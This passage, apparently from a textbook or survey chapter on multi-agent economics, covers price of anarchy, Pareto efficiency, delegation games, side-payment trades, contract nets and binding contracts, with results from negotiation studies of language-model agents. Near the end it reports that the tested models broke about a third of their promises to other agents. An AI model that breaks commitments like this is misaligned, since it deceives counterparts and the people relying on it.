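The comparison so far has been with efficient outcomes, whether or not self-interested agents would stay at them. The *price of anarchy* compares the best total with the total at the worst equilibrium, and the *price of stability* compares it with the total at the best equilibrium. *Price of Pareto Optimality in Hedonic Games*, a paper on agents who form groups, defines the corresponding ratio for the worst efficient outcome. It argues for the analogy on the grounds that efficiency is also a kind of stability, because the agents as a whole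 have no move that helps some of them and hurts none.

Three games from the previous section show why the equilibrium ratios and efficiency need separate checks.

| Game | Best total | Equilibrium totals | Price of stability | Price of anarchy | Equilibria efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-or-yield | 13 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Choice of standard | 11 | 11, 7 and about 3.6 | 1 | about 3.1 | The first two |
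| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |

The best-known example of the price of anarchy has two roads between the same two places. Wu, Möhring and Chen (2017) start from it in *Sefishness need not be bad*. One road always takes an hour. The other takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so at equilibrium everyone uses it and takes an hour. The average time is $x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1$, which is lowest when half the drivers use each road. Half then take an hour and half take 30 minutes, an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is the average time at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average, which is $1/(3/4) = 4/3$.

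This equilibrium is not Pareto-efficient, because an even split would save half the drivers 30 minutes without making anyone's trip longer. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the better outcome is unstable, since each driver on the slow road would gain by switching to the other road.

A tiny change makes the equilibrium efficient. Suppose the fixed road takes 1.01 hours instead of 1. Everyone still uses the other road and takes an hour, but anyone who moves to the fixed road now loses 36 seconds, so every other split hurts somebody. The price of anarchy hardly moves, from 1.333 to about 1.325. (Drivers who took turns on the fixed road would all gain over time, so this equilibrium fails the test with lotteries.)

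Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio on any road network where travel times rise in straight lines with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it. The argument is short. Let $f_a$ be the traffic on road $a$ at equilibrium, $g_a$ the traffic under some other routing, and $\tau_a(x) = c_a x + d_a$ the travel time, with $c_a$ and $d_a$ not negative. Every driver is already on a quickest route, so if travel times stayed as they are, rerouting could not reduce the total:

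$$\sum_a f_a \tau_a(f_a) \le \sum_a g_a \tau_a(f_a).$$

Each term on the right equals $g_a\tau_a(g_a) + c_a g_a(f_a - g_a)$. Since $g_a(f_a - g_a)$ is at most $f_a^2/4$, the second part is at most a quarter of $f_a\tau_a(f_a)$. Summed over all roads, the equilibrium's total time is therefore at most the other routing's total plus a quarter of the equilibrium's total, so it is at most 4/3 of the other routing's total.

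The ratio is larger when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. If the second road takes $x^4$ hours, roughly the shape that traffic engineers use, the two-road ratio is about 2.15, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises. The ratio also depends on how much traffic there is. With $T$ units of traffic and the original straight-line road, the equilibrium total is $T$ hours and the best is $T - 1/4$, so the ratio falls from 1.33 at $T=1$ to 1.03 at $T=10$, while the absolute loss stays at 1/4 hour. Wu and colleagues prove that the ratio tends to 1 as traffic grows in a broad class of traffic games, and they found it to be almost 1 for real traffic inside Beijing's second ring road. Drivers can still face long delays when the ratio is near 1, because it only measures how much rerouting could help.

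In this traffic model all equilibria have the same total, so the prices of anarchy and stability are equal. With a finite number of drivers they can differ, and improving one can worsen the other. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, found that tolls minimizing the price of anarchy give no better guarantee for the best equilibrium than for the worst, while tolls that make the best equilibrium optimal have a much higher price of anarchy.

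Efficiency needs checking case by case. Aumann and Dombb (2010), in *Pareto efficiency and approximate pareto efficiency in routing and load balancing games*, show that in some of these settings every equilibrium is efficient, and they bound the distance from efficiency in others. Legrand and Touati (2007), in *Non-Cooperative Scheduling of Multiple Bag-of-Task Applications*, complain that the price of anarchy can't separate efficient equilibria from inefficient ones. For an outcome $x$ they propose using

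$$\max_y \min_i \frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(x)},$$

the largest factor by which every agent's payoff could rise at once. In one of their examples, two programs compete for two computers and each finishes 3/4 of a task per unit of time. If each took the computer that suited it, both would finish 1, so the factor is 4/3. For keep-or-yield the factor is 1, meaning no inefficiency at all, although the total is 8 short.

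### When machines act for people

Sourbut and colleagues study what happens to total welfare when people delegate their choices to machines. In a *delegation game*, each person, or *principal*, has one agent, and only the agents act. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or a road along the beach.

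| | Car 2: Motorway | Car 2: Beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: Motorway** | cars (3, 3), passengers (2, 3) | cars (6, 2), passengers (3, 3) |
| **Car 1: Beach** | cars (2, 6), passengers (4, 6) | cars (0, 0), passengers (3, 0) |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and congest it. The cars' total is 6 out of a possible 8, and the passengers' total is 5 out of a possible 10. If the cars learned to cooperate and reached 8, the passengers' total would be 6 or 10, depending on which car took the beach road.

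Four measures separate the things that can go wrong:

- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. The calculation first rescales both sets of payoffs, so that only preferences count.
- **Individual capability** is how well an agent responds to what the others do. It is 1 for a best response and 0 for the worst possible one.
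- **Collective alignment** is how close the agents' own payoffs are to their shared total, with more weight on agents whose payoffs vary more.
- **Collective capability** is how much of the distance from the worst equilibrium to the best total the agents manage to cover by working together.

Agents can serve their own principals perfectly and still leave the principals as a group badly off. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.99, mutual defection gives each 0.01, and a lone defector gets 1 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Agents that share their principals' preferences exactly and never make a mistake will both defect. The average payoff is then lower than under mutual cooperation by 98% of the range between the worst and best conceivable averages. Other payoffs bring the loss as close to 100% as one likes. Sourbut and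 colleagues also give a family of games in which the loss approaches 100% even as the two players' preferences become almost identical.

The equilibria in these games are inefficient, but the loss can be just as large at an efficient equilibrium. If agent 2's best payoff in keep-or-yield is $L$, the loss is $(L-4)/(L+4)$ of the same range, which is half at the original $L = 12$ and about 99% at $L = 1{,}000$.

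They also show that if agents serve their principals perfectly and cooperate to maximise their own total, the outcome is Pareto-efficient for the principals but need not have the highest total for them. In keep-or-yield, suppose agent 1's software multiplies its principal's payoffs by ten. Its preferences are unchanged, but the agents' total is now 41 for keeping the machine (40 and 1) and 22 for yielding it (10 and 12). They agree to keep it, and their principals get a combined 5 instead of 13. Cooperating agents therefore need payoffs on the same scale as those of the people they serve, and checking each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

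The general bound puts these failures together. Let $w$ stand for average payoff, with a hat for the principals. Then

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-\mathrm{IA}_i) \;+\; r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0)\big] \;+\; R.$$

The left side is the principals' shortfall from their best average. In the first term on the right, $\mathrm{IA}_i$ is agent $i$'s alignment, $\hat m_i$ is the strength of its principal's preferences, and $K$ is a constant that depends on the measure of distance between preferences. In the brackets, $w_\star$ is the agents' best average, $w_0$ is their average at the worst equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the worst average they can settle on when each makes mistakes of a given size. $\mathrm{CC}$ is their collective capability, and $r^*$ converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder $R$ covers differences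 of scale, like the factor of ten above, and can be made zero when all the scales match or the agents have the same preferences.

The bound comes from replacing each principal's payoff with a rescaled version of its agent's payoff. This introduces an error at most proportional to the misalignment, once at the principals' best outcome and once at the actual outcome. The rest of the gap is the agents' own shortfall, which is limited by the definition of collective capability.

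Sourbut and colleagues ran their experiments on random games. In the main experiment, they held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, with 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in these small games, where agents coordinate easily, and collective alignment limited how well the principals could do even under otherwise ideal conditions. Welfare still rose with each measure in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds became looser. A further simulation of 100,000 outcomes confirmed that mismatched scales alone can lower the principals' welfare. These runs test the formulas, but random payoff tables are poor evidence of how often real delegated systems fail. Measuring a real system would also be hard. In their tests, capability was much harder to estimate from samples than alignment,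 because agents of fixed ability may never reach the better or worse outcomes needed for comparison.

### Is the sum the right yardstick?

Legrand and Touati think the shared-computer example shows a flaw in the ratio, not in the equal split. The split is efficient and fair, but the ratio penalizes it by a factor of $N$. In their view, inefficiency should instead mean distance from the whole Pareto frontier. They are right about that example, but whether their objection applies elsewhere depends on whether the low-total outcome is fairer, and often it isn't.

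| Case | Low-total outcome | High-total outcome | Higher minimum | Higher product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-or-yield | (4, 1) | (1, 12) | Tie | High total |
| Two goods | (0.51, 0.01) | (0.49, 0.99) | High total | High total |
| Sellers and buyers | (10, 10, 5) | (6, 6, 20) | High total | High total |
| Choice of standard | (3, 4) | (9, 2) | Low total | High total |
| Ten programs | 100 for one, 0.1 for the rest | 1,000 for one, 0 for the rest | Low total | Low total |

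Fairness gives a reason to prefer the low total only in the last two cases. In keep-or-yield, leximin breaks the tie in favour of the high total.

A utilitarian would answer that splitting the computer equally gives up 900 of program 1's tasks an hour so that the other nine programs can finish 0.9 between them. An owner equally likely to get any of the ten programs would expect 100 tasks an hour if program 1 ran alone and about 10 under the equal split. This is a strong argument if a task is worth the same whoever gets it. It is less persuasive to the other nine owners once they know which programs are theirs, unless program 1's owner can share the proceeds with them.

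Egalitarians object to the sum because it is the same whether one owner has everything or all ten share it. But protecting the worst-off can also give odd results. Bei and colleagues describe a queue like the earlier one, except that agent 1 now wants only good 1. With ten agents, the highest-product and leximin allocations both give agent 1 its good and leave the other nine with, say, 0.01 each. Leaving agent 1 with nothing would give the other nine 0.99 each. The first allocation is not obviously fairer. Still, Bei and colleagues prove that both rules always reach a total of at least 1 under their normalisation, so they lose at most a factor of $n$, while Pareto efficiency alone allows losses of order $n^2$. For two agents, the loss is a factor of at most 1.25 for the product and 1.5 for leximin.

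The bargaining view starts from the fallback, which is what each agent can insist on without an agreement. If the fallback in keep-or-yield is (4, 1), no outcome gives both agents more, so they have nothing to agree on and agent 1 keeps the machine. This is the only one of the three views that supports the low total there, and the reason is that agent 1 hasn't consented to a loss, not that (4, 1) is fair. Its weakness is that the fallback may reflect only who happened to control the machine first.

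A designer can judge an outcome solely by its own objective only when nobody else has a stake in the result. If one laboratory owns all ten programs and wants as many finished tasks as possible, the equal split wastes nine-tenths of what the computer could do, and its fairness to the programs is irrelevant. If the laboratory needs results from every program, it should include that requirement in $G$ and measure the gap using the revised $G$. In a delegation game, the same reasoning applies to the agents' payoffs but not to the principals'. If ten customers have each paid for a tenth of the machine, the operator can't dismiss their claims because it prefers to maximise the number of tasks.

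## Negotiated trades with and without side payments

In keep-or-yield, a payment from agent 2 to agent 1 could leave both better off. Tuomas Sandholm showed in 1998 that payments also work in a less obvious case, where many agents hold many tasks and trade them a few at a time. Endriss and colleagues later extended the model to resources and to agents without money.

### Deals that benefit everyone involved

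In the model, $n$ agents hold a finite set of indivisible resources. An *allocation* $A$ gives every resource to exactly one agent, and $u_i(A)$ is agent $i$'s payoff from its own bundle. Nobody cares what the others hold. A *deal* is a move from one allocation $A$ to another, $A'$, and it can involve any number of agents and resources at once. Side payments may come with it. A *payment function* $p$ lists them: agent $i$ pays $p(i)$ if the number is positive and receives money if it is negative, and

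$$\sum_i p(i) = 0,$$

so money only changes hands. An agent accepts a deal if its gain exceeds what it pays,

$$u_i(A') - u_i(A) > p(i),$$

and an agent whose bundle stays the same will also go along for no payment. The agents are short-sighted. They never take a loss now for the sake of a later deal, and they never hold out for better terms. Endriss and colleagues leave open how the agents settle on particular payments and assume that a deal goes ahead whenever suitable ones exist.

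*Lemma.* Payments that make a deal acceptable to everyone exist exactly when the deal raises total welfare.

*Proof.* Suppose such payments exist. Adding up the agents' conditions gives total gains on the left and the sum of the payments, which is zero, on the right. The total therefore rises. Now suppose the deal raises the total by $D > 0$. Let each agent pay its own gain minus an equal share of $D$:

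$$p(i) = u_i(A') - u_i(A) - \frac{D}{n}.$$

The gains and the $n$ shares both sum to $D$, so the payments sum to zero. Every agent ends up better off by $D/n$.

If agents 1 and 2 traded the use of the machine this way, $D$ would be 8. Agent 2, which gains 11 from the machine, would pay 11 − 4 = 7, and the payoffs would be 8 for agent 1 and 5 for agent 2.

Endriss and colleagues illustrate the model with Ann, who owns a chair and a table, and Bob, who owns neither.

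| | Nothing | Chair | Table | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's payoff** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| **Bob's payoff** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Total welfare is 7 while Ann has both the chair and the table, and it would be 8 if Bob had both. Before any payment, selling only the chair would lower Ann's welfare by 4 and raise Bob's by 3, while selling only the table would lower hers by 5 and raise his by 3. No price would make either sale acceptable to both. If Bob buys the pair for 7.5, each gains 0.5, and any price strictly between 7 and 8 would benefit both. They have to trade both pieces at once because selling either one alone would reduce total welfare.

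*Theorem (with payments).* Any sequence of acceptable deals ends, after finitely many steps, at an allocation with the highest total.

*Proof.* Every deal raises total welfare, so no allocation occurs twice. There are finitely many allocations, so the agents must eventually stop trading. Suppose they stopped at an allocation that did not maximize total welfare. Moving directly to one that did would raise the total, so by the lemma some payments would make that move acceptable, and the agents would not have stopped.

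It is no surprise that the best allocation is reachable, since a single deal may rearrange everything at once. The more important point is that any sequence of deals eventually reaches it, so a badly chosen early deal cannot prevent the group from getting there. Each deal also raises the total, so a negotiation that stops early keeps the gains made so far. However, with $n$ agents and $m$ resources, a sequence can run to $n^m - 1$ deals, which is just under ten billion for ten agents and ten resources.

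### Why payments merge efficiency with the highest total

The lemma depends on *transferable utility*, the assumption that payoff can pass between agents one for one, as money roughly does. Under this assumption, an outcome consists of an allocation and a set of payments, and it is Pareto efficient exactly when the allocation has the highest total payoff. If another allocation has a higher total, then by the lemma there is a change that everyone prefers, so the outcome isn't efficient. If the total is already the highest possible, payments can only redistribute it, and nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

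With side payments, the frontier on a plot of two agents' payoffs becomes the line along which the payoffs add up to the best total. The first section's frontier from (10, 0) to (0, 1) would become a line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The point (0, 1), which was efficient without side payments, would lie far inside the new frontier.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, gives a more extreme case. Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, which Alice can cash in for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Without payments, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 50 tokens each, worth 50 cents to her and $500 million to him. If Bob can pay Alice, that split is no longer efficient, because both could gain if he took every token and gave her part of the billion dollars. In the essay, they share the money equally. One reader objected that this puts no value on Bob's ability to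 cash in tokens at a better rate, and another argued that Alice should expect no more than the dollar she could have made with all 100. Even when payments make it efficient for Bob to take every token, he and Alice still have to bargain over the money.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026), which tests negotiation between language-model agents, makes the same separation in its formulas. The price cancels out of the sum of the buyer's and seller's payoffs, so it only divides the surplus. Other terms can create surplus when they matter more to one side than to the other.

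### Coase's argument

Coase had made a similar argument about legal rights. In the example of the confectioner and the doctor again, suppose the mortars add 100 a year to the confectioner's income and the noise costs the doctor 60. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner can buy permission to run the mortars for anything between 60 and 100. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor will offer at most 60 for silence, and the confectioner will refuse. The mortars run in both cases, but the court's ruling determines whether the confectioner has to pay the doctor.

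This is the idea behind the *Coase theorem*, that when bargaining is free and rights are clear, the outcome is efficient whoever holds the right at first. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) points out that Coase gave no exact formulation. The theorem could mean that every starting point leads to the same final distribution, or only that each leads to some optimal one. The convergence theorem is an exact version for indivisible resources, since it holds from any initial allocation. The first, stronger reading also holds in that model unless several allocations tie for the highest total welfare.

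Both conditions can fail. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms that automate jobs reduce demand for one another's products. A firm can bargain with its own workers, but the harm falls on all the other firms, and the paper argues that a coalition of every firm would not hold together. The thousands of buyers in the earlier pricing example face a similar problem. Clear rights also matter when agents learn from experience and reason imperfectly. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes results in which learning agents may be unable to reach the highest total welfare without property rights, while suitable transfers restore a version of Coase's conclusion.

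### Trading without payments

Agents without money can still agree on any deal that is a Pareto improvement. Endriss and colleagues don't insist that everyone gains, because an agent should be willing to give away something it has no use for. (With money, somebody could always offer a penny for it.)

*Theorem (without payments).* Any sequence of such deals ends at a Pareto-efficient allocation.

The proof is nearly the same. Each deal raises total welfare, so the sequence must end. It cannot end at an inefficient allocation, because a Pareto improvement would still be available as a further deal.

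But the guarantee is much weaker. Ann keeps her furniture and the total stays at 7, just as the single item in the first section stays with the agent that values it at 4. The order of deals now also matters. Suppose an agent owns a tool that is worthless to it, worth 1 to a second agent and 10 to a third. If it gives the tool to the second agent, trade stops there with a total of 1. With money, the third agent could buy the tool from the second for, say, 5. Payments therefore make more deals possible at the start and also let a group correct early mistakes.

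Endriss and colleagues found one class of problems in which money is unnecessary. If each resource is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent, and a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, then whenever total welfare is below its maximum, some agent holds a resource that is worth 0 to it and 1 to another agent, and can hand it over without loss. The tool example falls outside this class only because the tool is worth 10 to the third agent rather than 1.

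### How complicated the deals must be

Sandholm sorted deals by their structure. In the simplest, one agent passes one resource to another. In a *cluster deal* one agent passes several resources to another, as Ann does. In a *swap* two agents exchange one resource each, and in a *multi-agent deal* several agents each pass at most one resource to each of the others. A *combined deal* may mix all of these.

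In general, a few simple types of deal are not enough to reach the highest total. Endriss and colleagues, who corrected and extended a result of Sandholm's, prove that any deal can be necessary if it does not split into two separate deals between different groups of agents. For each such deal, there are some payoffs and some starting allocation from which the agents cannot reach the highest total without that exact deal.

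Let the deal lead from $A$ to $A'$, and pick one agent $j$ whose bundle changes. Give every agent a payoff of 1 for its bundle under $A'$. Give every agent except $j$ a payoff of 1 for its bundle under $A$ as well, and let all other bundles be worth 0. The total payoff is $n$ at $A'$ and $n-1$ at $A$. In any third allocation, at least one agent has a bundle that it holds under neither $A$ nor $A'$, since otherwise the deal could be split into separate deals. The total there is at most $n-1$, so the move to $A'$ is the only one from $A$ that raises the total. Even agents whose payoffs are only 0 or 1 may therefore need a deal among all of them at once. The same construction works without payments, where the deal is needed to reach an efficient allocation.

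But single-resource sales are enough to reach the maximum total when payoffs are *additive*, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. The total is then the sum, over all resources, of what each is worth to its holder. If it is below the maximum, some agent holds a resource that another agent values more, and selling that resource to the other agent raises the total. Reaching the maximum takes at most $m(n-1)$ such sales. The two goods in the previous section are an example. Agent 2 can buy good a for between 0.51 and 0.99, agent 1 can buy good b for between 0.01 and 0.49, and the total rises from 0.52 to 1.48. Ann's payoffs aren't additive, because the pair is worth 7 to her and the separate pieces only 2 and 3.

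### The Contract Net and contracts that agents cannot undo

The Contract Net protocol also typically produces single-resource deals. Reid Smith introduced it in 1980 as a way to hand out tasks, and designers now adapt it for agents built on language models. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, a manager announces a task, contractors send bids with estimates such as completion time, the manager awards the contract, and the winner does the work and reports back. Repeated contracting can minimize the total cost if each task's cost is independent of the others. But if two deliveries to the same street are cheaper together, awarding them one at a time can leave the agents stuck, as it would Ann and Bob.

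The convergence theorem also requires agents to be able to retrade what they have already traded. Clients often forbid this because they want the contractor they hired to do the job. In *Inefficiencies in Task Allocation for Multiagent Planning with Bilateral Deals*, De Weerdt and van der Krogt study agents who contract in pairs and cannot pass on or cancel their contracts. They prove that total welfare can then be arbitrarily far below the optimum, for either of two reasons.

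One problem is missing information. Suppose an agent can carry out only one of two tasks, which bring equal rewards. It believes that outside help costs 1 for each task, but help for the second actually costs $\alpha$, which can be arbitrarily large. In this example, the first task yields a profit of $\alpha$ and the second a profit of 1. If the agent happens to contract out the second task first, it loses almost all of the possible profit when $\alpha$ is large.

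The other reason is self-interest, which applies even when everyone knows the costs. Agent 1 can do one of its own tasks alone for a profit of 1, leaving agent 3 free to help agent 2 with a task that yields a profit of $1 + 2\alpha$. Or agent 1 can hire agent 3 for a different task, also for a profit of 1. Agent 2 must then fall back on a task that needs agent 1's help and yields a profit of only 1. Total profit is $2 + 2\alpha$ in the first case and 2 in the second, but agent 1 prefers the second whenever its shares of the two small profits add up to more than 1. The loss occurs because pairwise deals are permanent. If agents could reopen contracts, agent 2 would pay to release agent 3, and the loss would disappear.

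De Weerdt and van der Krogt then generated 400 random problems with eight agents and up to 80 tasks. Self-interested choices reached 87% of the best total on average, and choices made without cost information reached 67%. No result came close to the worst case, although real problems may be quite different from random ones. The results suggest that sharing cost estimates would help more than making agents less selfish.

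Delaying commitment is a less drastic remedy than reopening contracts. In *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026), a bidder can make a provisional proposal, then revise or withdraw it once the manager discloses more about priorities and forecasts.

### Obstacles to reaching the highest total

Even with free recontracting, somebody has to find the right deal. Endriss and colleagues show that deciding whether any allocation has a total welfare above a given level is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The proof turns a standard packing puzzle into a negotiation. The puzzle is to choose non-overlapping sets with a large total weight from a collection of weighted sets that may overlap. In the negotiation, the sets' elements become resources, and each set becomes an agent that wants exactly the resources in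 it and values them at the set's weight. One more agent, indifferent to all resources, takes the leftovers. Any method for finding the best allocation would then solve the puzzle. In open markets, agents must also find each other. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation of customers' and businesses' agents, consumer welfare came closer to the best attainable when the customers' agents received the three best-matching businesses directly than when they had to search for them.

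A trade with side payments can fail because the buyer has too little money. Bob needs more than 7 to buy the furniture, so if he has only 5, Ann keeps it. Endriss and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume unlimited funds when agents contract out tasks, but questionable when they divide up resources. Limited funds also distort the measure of welfare, because a total based on what agents will pay gives more weight to those with more to spend.

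Some payoff may also be lost in a transfer. Bob will pay at most 8 and Ann needs more than 7, so a fee that took more than an eighth of the payment would block their deal. Some payoffs don't transfer at all. A robot's reward, for example, is a number inside its training process, and the robot cannot give it to another robot unless the designer builds a way to do so.

Trades can also fail because of private information. If Ann doesn't know that Bob's limit is 8, she may hold out for 8.5 and lose the sale, and Bob has a reason to pretend that his limit is lower. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary, self-financing procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade in such cases. The convergence theorem avoids this problem by assuming that agents make every deal that could benefit them all.

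Finally, the model assumes that each agent cares only about its own bundle, which rules out deals that harm outsiders, like the two sellers' agreement on a high price.

### How much surplus AI agents realise

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) tested ten current language models, each bargaining with copies of itself. In one setting, two agents exchanged units of two resources without money. GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the maximum total gain when the agents knew only which resource the other preferred, and 90.8% when they knew each other's exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 improved on average with exact values, from 72.1% to 85.6%, but in one of its negotiations the extra knowledge lowered the total. When the agents knew only the preferences, they swapped two units of each resource and reached the maximum. When they knew the exact values, one agent pushed for two units in return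 for one. Because it could not ask for money, it could take a larger share only by changing the trade itself. It gained more, but the total dropped to 75% of the maximum.

When agents can pay each other, one agent's larger share need not reduce the total gain, since the price only divides the surplus. Yet agents can demand so much that no trade happens. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price and could not revise it. Once the agents knew everyone's exact values and costs, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum gain, and Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Profitable trades fell through because sellers asked for more than buyers offered.

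Agents that can make repeated offers do better, but they take longer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a quantity and a payment, in which only the buyer knew the state of demand. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the best possible surplus. They took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and when delay reduced the surplus, the loss was between 21% and 34% of the best possible surplus. The weakest group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. These mistakes undermine the lemma, because agreement no longer shows that the total has gone up if agents accept deals that hurt them.

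In a sale of one item, any agreed price realises the whole surplus, so the total depends on whether the two sides agree when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) ran 15,000 such negotiations among five models released by 2025. The model that captured the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals, by opening far from its limit and then conceding steadily. Buyers that conceded quickly captured the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

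People also miss possible gains when trades are limited and players don't know each other's values. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, gave groups of three players coloured chips with private values. Green chips, worth 50 cents to everyone, served as money. They compared each group's total gain with the highest possible gain that left no player worse off than at the start. In the version with three colours, people reached 59% of that maximum and language models from 2024 reached 62%. Programs that updated their estimates of the others' values after every offer reached up to 80%, although the other players often rejected their proposals.

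Total welfare is harder to measure when agents trade real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 on behalf of 69 employees. The $4,000 is the money that changed hands, which can differ greatly from what buyers and sellers gained. People represented by the stronger of two models received about $2.68 more as sellers and paid about $2.45 less as buyers. These price differences only shift surplus between people, but the stronger agents also completed about two more deals each. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which shows that an agent can judge a deal acceptable even when the person it represents gains little or nothing from it.

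*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies the closest match to keep-or-yield. Two agents cross a board, using one chip for each square, and on some boards one agent can reach its goal alone while the other needs help. Each leftover chip is worth 5 points to an agent that reaches its goal, so the dependent agent could reward the other by using its own chips for some of the other's moves. The six models tested, mostly from 2025, could promise such help but not bind themselves to it, and they broke about a third of their promises. No model found an arrangement that left both agents better off than playing alone on any board where only one agent needed help.

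## Binding contracts agreed before play

A binding contract fixes, before anyone acts, which payments will follow which actions. In keep-or-yield, where any payment between 3 and 11 for the machine would leave both agents better off, suppose agent 2 promises agent 1 a payment of 7 for yielding. The game becomes:

| | Agent 2: Small | Agent 2: Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Keep** | (4, 1), total 5 | (3, 0), total 3 |
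| **Agent 1: Yield** | (7, −6), total 1 | (8, 5), total 13 |

Yield now strictly dominates Keep for agent 1, and agent 2 prefers the large job if it expects agent 1 to yield. The only equilibrium has payoffs (8, 5), for the full total of 13.

A promise of 3.5 would also leave both agents better off at the new outcome, but they might not reach it. If agent 1 expected agent 2 to take the small job, it would still keep the machine, because 4 is more than 3.5, so the old equilibrium would survive alongside the new one. Agent 2 can remove the old equilibrium by promising to pay 3.1 if it takes the large job and 4.1 if it takes the small one. Agent 1 then does better by yielding in either case, so it yields, and agent 2 takes the large job and pays only 3.1. The promise of 4.1 changes what agent 1 does even though agent 2 never has to pay it, and promises of this sort also make contracts risky.

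### When promises backfire

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example based on a lopsided version of Chicken.

| | Agent 2: Swerve | Agent 2: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Swerve** | (0, 0), total 0 | (1, 2), total 3 |
| **Agent 1: Straight** | (2, 0), total 2 | (−10, −10), total −20 |

The best total is 3, when agent 1 swerves and agent 2 drives straight. Agent 1 would rather reverse the roles and get 2, but it can't credibly threaten to drive straight whatever agent 2 does, because it would lose 10 in a crash. So it promises to pay 20 to agent 2 if agent 1 swerves and agent 2 doesn't, which changes the payoffs for that outcome to (−19, 22). Driving straight is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 swerves. No payment is made, and the payoffs are (2, 0), for a total 1 lower than the best.

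The trick requires a promise of more than 11, because with a smaller one agent 1 would still prefer swerving to crashing. An agent cannot use the trick if nobody would believe a promise that large.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, model agents who simultaneously announce binding promises, which can depend on everybody's actions, and then play the resulting game. Everyone knows all the payoffs, and contracts cost nothing to write or enforce. The model's solutions are *subgame-perfect equilibria*, which are Nash equilibria that remain equilibria from every point of a multi-step game, which rules out empty threats. Even under these ideal conditions, the outcome can be inefficient. Some games have an efficient equilibrium without promises but lose it when agents can make them.

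Their main tool is an agent's *solo payoff*, the most it could secure if it were the only one allowed to make promises. If its promises leave several equilibria, the solo payoff is calculated from the one that is worst for it. With two agents, definite promises can lead to a definite outcome only if each agent gets at least its solo payoff. An agent with less could cancel the other's promises by promising the same sums back, and then add the promises it would have made alone.

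Jackson and Wilkie apply this to two people who can each contribute to a public good. If both contribute, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get 0. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other person gets 4. Earlier economists had proposed that each person promise the other 2 for contributing, which makes contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other does. But if the first person instead promises the second 1.1 for each contribution either of them makes, the first has a reason not to contribute, while the second still contributes to get the payment. The first then gets 2.9 and the second gets 0.1, so the total is 3 instead of 4. Each person's solo payoff is 3, and no outcome can give both that much.

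Small changes in the payoffs can reverse the result, even when the game remains a prisoner's dilemma with the same ranking of outcomes. If each person gets 3 when both contribute and 1 when neither does, while a lone contributor gets 0 and the other person gets 4, the solo payoffs are again 3 each. Mutual contribution now provides those payoffs, so promises can support it.

Keep-or-yield fails the test. Agent 1's solo payoff is 4, which it gets by promising nothing. Agent 2's is 10, more than it could get by simply buying the machine at a price agent 1 likes. Agent 2 first promises to pay 1.1 to agent 1 if agent 1 keeps the machine and agent 2 takes the small job. The small job would then leave agent 2 with −0.1, so agent 2 has committed itself to the large job. Keeping the machine is now worth only 3 to agent 1, so a further promise of 2.1 is enough to make it yield. The payoffs are (3.1,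 9.9). The total is 13, but agent 1 is worse off than without contracts.

Agent 1 would respond by promising the same sums back, which restores the original game and its payoff of 4. The two solo payoffs add up to 14 and the best total is 13, so whatever definite promises the agents make, at least one of them wants to change its own. Under the contract that gave (8, 5), for example, agent 2 could get almost 10 instead. Any equilibrium of the promise stage therefore involves randomising over promises, and the agents can't count on a total of 13.

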